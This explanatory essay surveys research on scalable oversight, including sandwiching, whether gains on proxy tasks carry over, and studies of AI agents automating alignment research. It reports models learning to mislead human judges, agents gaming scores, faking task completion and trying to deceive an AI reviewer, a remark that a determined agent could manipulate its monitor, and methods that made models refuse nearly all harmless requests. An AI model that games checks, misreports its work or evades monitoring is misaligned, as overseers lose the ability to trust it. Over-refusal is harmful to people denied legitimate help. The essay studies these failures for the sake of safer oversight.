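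Ren and colleagues conclude that QuALITY and GPQA are ability tests. A company could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They also argue that many oversight methods developed on such tests are really ways to make models more capable.

The objection clearly applies to the laboratory whose team went from 75 to 91. It is much weaker when researchers compare methods on the same model. If people using one model score 70 with one technique and 75 with another, the model's ability can't explain the 5-point difference. Ren and colleagues calculated their correlations by comparing different models. They accept a similar distinction for the Brier score, which measures how accurate stated probabilities are. They consider it highly misleading for comparing calibration between models, but say it may isolate calibration when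 researchers compare techniques on one model.

Sandwiching also requires a test on which more capable models score higher. If capability did not affect the score, no model could outperform the overseers.

Using the same model for every method is not always enough, because one method may use it more heavily than another. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and others in which debate between models was no better at reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of responses. If a debate takes six responses from the model, the fair comparison is with the best use of six responses without a debate. A method that only matches that result may still be useful, but it has made the model more accurate without helping the overseer detect when the model is wrong.

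### Scoring the flaw as well as the verdict

A judge or critic can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Suppose a critic rejects 80 of 100 flawed solutions but identifies the error in only 55 of those 80. The other 25 rejections may come from a general tendency to reject long answers or unfamiliar notation. Grading the verdicts against an ordinary answer key would still count all 80 as successes.

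*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents datasets that can be used to tell these cases apart. The datasets cover medicine, law, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts checked the correct solutions and marked where the flawed ones went wrong or explained why. A critic gets separate scores for its verdicts and for identifying the errors.

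A model that can tell correct solutions from flawed ones can't always identify the error. On a set based on GPQA, GPT-4o told them apart about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at identifying the error. The best model identified the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions. The critics had the most trouble with arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the problem in 40% of these, compared with a human baseline of 26%.

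This kind of score could help explain a disappointing debate result. If judges become less accurate on harder questions, they may be failing to follow good arguments, or the debaters may be winning with bad ones. With the errors marked in advance, researchers could check whether the debaters had pointed to a real flaw.

However, the marks are also a kind of label. A language model decides whether the critic's description matches the expert's, and a critic who finds a different but real flaw may get no credit. Experts often disagreed about the programming arguments. Many of the flaws are also deliberate, and a deceptive model might introduce other kinds.

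The highest achievable score is itself uncertain. On the GPQA set, o3 was given both the correct and the flawed solution, and its description of the first error agreed with the expert's 78.5% of the time. The best critic's 69% may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

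## Whether gains on a proxy task carry over to the true task

A proxy task is one that researchers can score and study in place of the true task, the one they care about. Bowman and colleagues hold that progress on labelled questions is progress on overseeing AI in general. That is right only if a technique that helps people with exam questions also helps them with questions that nobody can mark.

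### The case for expecting transfer

In her 2021 post, Cotra gave a reason for optimism. Suppose a technique lets people with no medical training supervise a model as well as nurses could, and lets nurses supervise it as well as specialists could. Suppose similar techniques do the same in law and programming, and the less expert group never uses any input from the more expert one. Cotra saw "no particular reason" why the technique should stop working once a model is slightly better than the best specialists.

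When a model surpasses the best human experts, researchers have nobody to check its results. But passing that point may not change how well the technique works, since a specialist supervising a slightly better model is in much the same position as a nurse supervising a model slightly better than a nurse. If Cotra is right, researchers could do most of the work while experts can still tell them whether it is succeeding.

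The argument requires success in several domains and with overseers at several levels, and few experiments have attempted this. The 2022 experiment had two tasks and one small group of people for each. The argument also covers only a small step past the experts. One could repeat it for each new model, but the risks add up. If each step has a 95% chance of working, the chance that ten in a row all work is about 60%.

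### Feedback that rewards looking good

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, commented on Cotra's post that the most likely failure was a system "designed to look good to human supervisors without actually being good". He thought any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback was useless at best and possibly harmful, since work that looks good to supervisors will also look good to investors and engineers.

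Wentworth considered sandwiching the most promising part of the proposal, because experts who had no part in the training can tell whether a result is good or only looks good. But he thought there was an 80% chance that a solution that works across domains would require major conceptual progress. He compared the problem to that of a business owner who doesn't know the law and needs a contract drafted by a lawyer who doesn't know the business. People have faced this problem for centuries, and Wentworth would still expect a better contract from a business owner who is also an expert in law.

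Rohin Shah, another researcher, replied that a business owner who could study the law for a year might do just as well. A year is too long to spend on one contract, but AI assistants might eventually supply the equivalent of a year's thought. Cotra agreed with Wentworth about the danger and about keeping experts out of the training, but not about the difficulty. She thought so few people had tried that nobody knew whether the problem was "pretty easy" or "very hard", and that attempts at sandwiching could produce the conceptual progress.

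A 2024 experiment supports Wentworth's concern. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models with a reward for approval, without telling them to mislead anyone, and had people judge the answers under a time limit of three to ten minutes. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on QuALITY, the reading test, and by 18 points on programming problems.

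If the researchers hadn't had the right answers, they could have mistaken the rise in approval for progress. A model's score on a proxy can rise because its overseers have become better at finding errors or because the model has become better at hiding them, and only the first is likely to help on the true task.

### Tasks on which experts are wrong too

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make a more general case against relying on proxies. They examine a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next AI system is safe.

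Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Human judgement is reliable on many other fuzzy tasks. For example, people can't write down a rule for recognising a bus in a photograph, but they recognise buses reliably. Bowkis and colleagues put most writing in the same category, so models' skill at writing is little evidence that they will do well on tasks where human feedback is misleading.

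Expert judgement can be wrong even when it is widely shared. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Consulting more physicists in 1880 would not have exposed the mistake, because they shared it.

Scientists often correct such mistakes when later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers can't rely on this, because evidence that a powerful system is unsafe may appear only after its release. Somebody has to judge before release what the tests imply about the system's behaviour in use, and how much confidence they justify when taken together.

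Combining studies can give the wrong answer even if each study is sound. Suppose ten papers conclude that a model is safe, and each had a 30% chance of reaching that conclusion about an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, the chance of all ten being wrong about an unsafe model is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten would be wrong if it were, the chance of all ten being wrong is at least 5%.

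Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make errors that are harder to find than errors made by humans. Training on approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the rest. Agents may also make mistakes no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Some kinds of misbehaviour also seem to get worse as tasks get harder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. A method that looks safe on easy tasks may therefore face more misbehaviour on hard ones.

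This argument limits how far Cotra's applies. She extrapolates from cases where a less expert group learns to match a more expert group that is right. When the experts share the layperson's mistake, there is no better group to match, and success at every lower level is weak evidence of what will happen.

### Three conditions and a circle

One response is to train an agent on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. The proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. They list three conditions for this to work:

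1. Doing well on the proxy reliably indicates doing well on the true task.
2. This link still holds when the agent moves from training to real use.
3. The agent's performance on the two tasks also survives that move.

Suppose the existing honesty tests are so obvious that a dishonest model recognises them and behaves well. An agent could predict every result correctly and learn nothing about detecting dishonesty, so the link in condition 1 would not exist. If older models couldn't recognise the tests but newer ones can, the link existed and then broke, which violates condition 2. If the agent gets worse at predicting results for newer models, condition 3 fails.

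Bowkis and colleagues are less worried about conditions 2 and 3, because developers can keep training an agent on data from real use. Condition 1 is more difficult. Checking it requires comparing performance on the proxy with performance on the true task, but researchers use a proxy because they can't measure performance on the true task.

They see two ways to avoid this circularity. Researchers could develop a theory of generalisation that predicts when a skill will carry over, or they could find a better way to evaluate the true task, perhaps with scalable oversight. The second option has the same problem, because researchers also develop oversight techniques on tasks they can score. Debate and similar techniques break a hard question into easier ones, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that some of the easier questions will still require judgement, and that existing techniques have no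 good way of recombining answers whose errors are correlated.

A technique developed on a proxy, such as exam questions, might still work well on the true task. But nobody would be able to tell whether it did, and a developer needs to know that when deciding whether to release a system.

### Nine agents and one metric

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 show how far gains carried over when AI agents searched for ways to raise a score. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had given nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents a problem posed by Burns and colleagues, that of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR).

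The weak model, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, had half a billion parameters, and the strong one, Qwen3-4B-Base, had four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent started from a different research direction, and they shared their findings. Agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few ideas and did less well.

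A PGR of 0.97 would mean that weak labels were almost as good as true ones. However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 therefore probably comes from picking methods that happened to do well on those questions. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the two researchers were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones.

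Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' methods to checking mathematics solutions and computer code, changing only the settings. The agents' best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on mathematics but not on code, because it relied on the strong model's answers before training, which were much worse for code.

The most demanding test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The method the researchers chose for it had reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment. It combines the strong model's own leaning with an estimate of how reliable the weak label is. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being the better one, the weak label favours B, and labels of that kind are right 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

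(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

The method therefore favours A over the label. If the strong model had given A only 52%, the result for A would be 42%, and the method would favour the label. In the production test, the model's predictions were rarely confident enough to correct a label. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they asked the model for its preferences in the wrong way, and they hadn't tried letting it reason first. They may be right, in which case fixing this would improve the result. But the PGR of 0.78 did not indicate that the first attempt would fail.

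### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem.

- On mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one.
- On code, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which of those groups tended to be correct.
- They also wrote and ran their own tests of the code.
- They trained many versions that differed only in their random starting point, and kept the luckiest.
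- They changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the true label.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed no more than about ten in hundreds of hours.

Running code is normally a good way to check whether it works. It counts as cheating here only because the experiment stands in for tasks where no such check exists. An agent that finds the check has solved the proxy without making progress on the true task. The researchers could recognise these tricks as irrelevant because they understood the experiment's purpose, and they say they still found the agents' methods easy to understand. They expect the methods to become harder to understand if developers train agents purely on results.

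### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August) tested agents on a more practical task. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour. The teams had up to 48 hours for each kind, and each attempt could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks per behaviour. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score had been closed. They then took the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%.

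| Behaviour | Share closed | What the withheld test used |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the goal) | 96% | Text adventures that pit reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | New situations that encourage deception |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent using tools |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | An unfamiliar kind of jailbreak |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people and new occupations |
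| Privacy violation | 57% | A regulation left out of the other tests |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from the same benchmark |
| Hallucination | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | 26% | False premises, pressed over several turns |

Nobody knows whether such small models can reach a perfect score, so the 26% for sycophancy could mean that the method is poor or that little more was possible. The percentages also can't be used to compare the difficulty of the ten behaviours, since they involve different models and benchmarks.

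The gains carried over to other tests. For all ten behaviours, the model trained with the agents' top method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains remained when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also behaved better in almost all audits with Petri, a tool in which one AI improvises conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour and another grades the results. No method had been selected for its Petri score in this part of the study, so the Petri results are better evidence than high scores on the original benchmarks.

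The methods also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven behaviours they made proposals for. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

### When the gains did not carry over

Optimising several benchmarks at once seems to have been important for transfer. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other benchmarks from the usual set, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. On the benchmark normally withheld, it closed 69.4%. Anyone who tested for transfer only on that withheld benchmark would have concluded that the method generalised well.

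Three teams each optimised for a different jailbreak benchmark. Every team improved its own score, but the winning methods barely changed the average score on unseen benchmarks. A test made up only of harmful requests is a flawed proxy, because a model can score well by refusing everything. On one such benchmark, methods that the researchers rejected for making models refuse too much closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted. On another, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. In the worst case, a model complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The researchers caught this because they knew about the flaw and had a separate check for it, which they couldn't have had for a flaw they didn't know about.

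Even with several benchmarks, further benchmark gains eventually brought little improvement in the audits. For two of the behaviours, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the ranking on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
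| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle brought a large improvement in the audits, but moving from the middle to the top brought almost none for prompt injection and none for deception. Chen and colleagues offer three possible explanations: the benchmarks may be unable to drive further improvement, the small models may be near their limit, or the improvement may continue too slowly for this test to detect. They tested only four methods for each of two behaviours, so they can't tell which is right. Whichever it is, further gains on a proxy may improve the true task less than earlier gains of the same size did.

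### A production checkpoint and suspected cheating

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Measured against the released model instead of a perfect score, Sonnet 5 closed 65/72, or 90%, of the gap.

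The August result is compatible with the failed production test in April because the two tests were different. In April, the researchers took a method that agents had found on small models and tried it on a large one. In August, Sonnet 5 searched for a solution on the large model itself, and its score came from the same kind of Petri audit whose results it was trying to improve. The August test therefore shows that an agent can improve a near-production model on a chosen measure, but not whether the improvement carries over to anything else. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

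A monitor checked all 1,601 attempts in the main experiments for cheating and found it in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 ranked in the top three for its behaviour, and none became a method that the researchers reported.

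The 2.4% is probably a minimum. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have had the same blind spots in both roles. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that an agent more determined to cheat could manipulate the evaluation itself.

### Why another labelled test is weaker evidence

In both studies, transfer means that a gain on some scored tests was followed by a gain on others. This rules out the simplest failure, where a method works only on the questions it was developed with, but it is much weaker evidence about tasks that nobody can score.

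One reason gains on one test may carry over to another is that both tests have the same weaknesses. In the April study, some of the shortcuts in mathematics and code also worked on the harder questions meant to expose them. An agent that relies on the most common answer to a problem can do well on new problems for the same reason it did well on the old ones.

Researchers also choose new tests that are fairly similar to the original ones. Chen and colleagues required each withheld benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the originals. They distinguish lying under pressure from lying on instruction, and they didn't expect a remedy for one to cure the other. This is a sensible way to test whether a remedy works for the problem it was designed for, but the true task may involve a mechanism that nobody has thought of.

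The study also tested only ten behaviours, and these were not a random sample of all alignment failures, because the researchers needed behaviours that people already knew how to measure. Even if the sample were random, ten successes out of ten would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to hard-to-supervise research.

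Adding more tests of the same kind would not remove the most serious doubt. An assistant that has learned to report what is true and one that has learned to report what experts would accept would give the same answer to every question the experts get right, so no number of tests with correct expert labels could tell them apart. Their answers would differ only where the experts are wrong. The labels would be wrong there too, so the assistant that repeats the experts' mistake would score higher.

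### As the gap grows

Cotra's argument concerns a model only slightly better than its overseers, so it matters how quickly oversight deteriorates as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it, and rate both with Elo scores, the system that chess players use. If the model's rating in the game is *d* points higher, the overseer's chance of winning is

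1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

An overseer wins half the time when the two ratings are equal, and about 9% of the time when it is rated 400 points lower. But skill at a particular game doesn't always rise at the same rate as general ability. In the model, skill stays flat while a player is too weak to understand the game, rises with general ability, then levels off when there is nothing more to gain. A 400-point gap in general ability can therefore mean a larger or smaller gap in oversight skill.

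They also analysed a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This is close to the repeated small steps that Cotra's argument would need. For a total gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated these success rates:

| Game | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
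| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap grows. The formula gives a gradual decline with no sharp change at the level of human experts, which fits Cotra's view that this level isn't a natural breaking point. But a technique can decline gradually and still become too unreliable to use. The differences between games matter just as much for transfer, since someone who had tested oversight only in debates would have been far too optimistic about finding backdoors. These games all have a known winner, so the estimates are themselves results on proxy tasks.

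### Designs that could test transfer

Cotra saw no particular reason for a technique that helps less expert overseers to fail with specialists. An experiment could test this by varying the overseers' expertise. Suppose medical students, nurses and general practitioners all supervise the same model, and specialists judge the results. For each group, researchers measure how much of the gap to specialist supervision the technique closes. If the figures are 60%, 62% and 61%, there is some reason to expect that the technique would also help specialists supervise a slightly better model. If they are 75%, 55% and 30%, the benefit shrinks as the overseers become more expert. That could happen if the technique mainly supplies textbook knowledge, which specialists already have, so it would not help them.

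A stricter version would develop the technique with only the students and nurses, predict the result for the general practitioners, and then test that prediction once. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment on a draft of Cotra's post, saying that if a method stops a model from fooling people who are easy to fool, people who are hard to fool can check whether it really worked. He added that this is reliable only if researchers don't try too many times and the model isn't capable enough to fool both groups.

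Withheld domains can test whether a technique depends on the subject. After seeing how inventive their agents were, Wen and colleagues recommended developing methods on several domains and then testing them on entirely new datasets. The single-benchmark results from August suggest using more than one withheld test. It would also help to take the answers from different kinds of evidence, such as expert opinion in one domain, formal proofs in another and later events in a third. A method that had learned only to satisfy experts would then be less likely to pass every test.

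Bowkis and colleagues have doubts about proxies but recommend experiments much like Cotra's. They suggest tasks that are hard for non-experts to supervise but easy for experts. They want some of these tasks to involve pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated, because existing techniques handle correlated errors badly. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. This would show which kinds of error reviewers miss, at least among the kinds an agent can produce on request.

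Another proposed test uses research completed after a model's training data ended. Researchers would give an agent the notes, code and meeting records from an early stage of a project and see whether it could continue the work as well as the original team. Alternatively, teams of non-experts, organised in different ways, could try to reach the project's conclusion with the agent's help. The agent can't have memorised the result, and the work requires judgement that exam questions leave out, such as deciding which of two conflicting experiments to trust.

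There are few such projects for the newest models, so Bowkis and colleagues suggest also using weaker models with earlier training cutoffs. The sample is also biased towards projects that reached a clear conclusion, and some of the published conclusions will turn out to be wrong.

The most informative projects would be those in which most experts at first expected the wrong result. An assistant that has learned to repeat expert opinion would fail on these projects, while one that follows the evidence could succeed, so the projects could distinguish the two assistants when ordinary labels can't. Such projects are probably rare, and researchers can use only those in which somebody has already discovered the experts' mistake.
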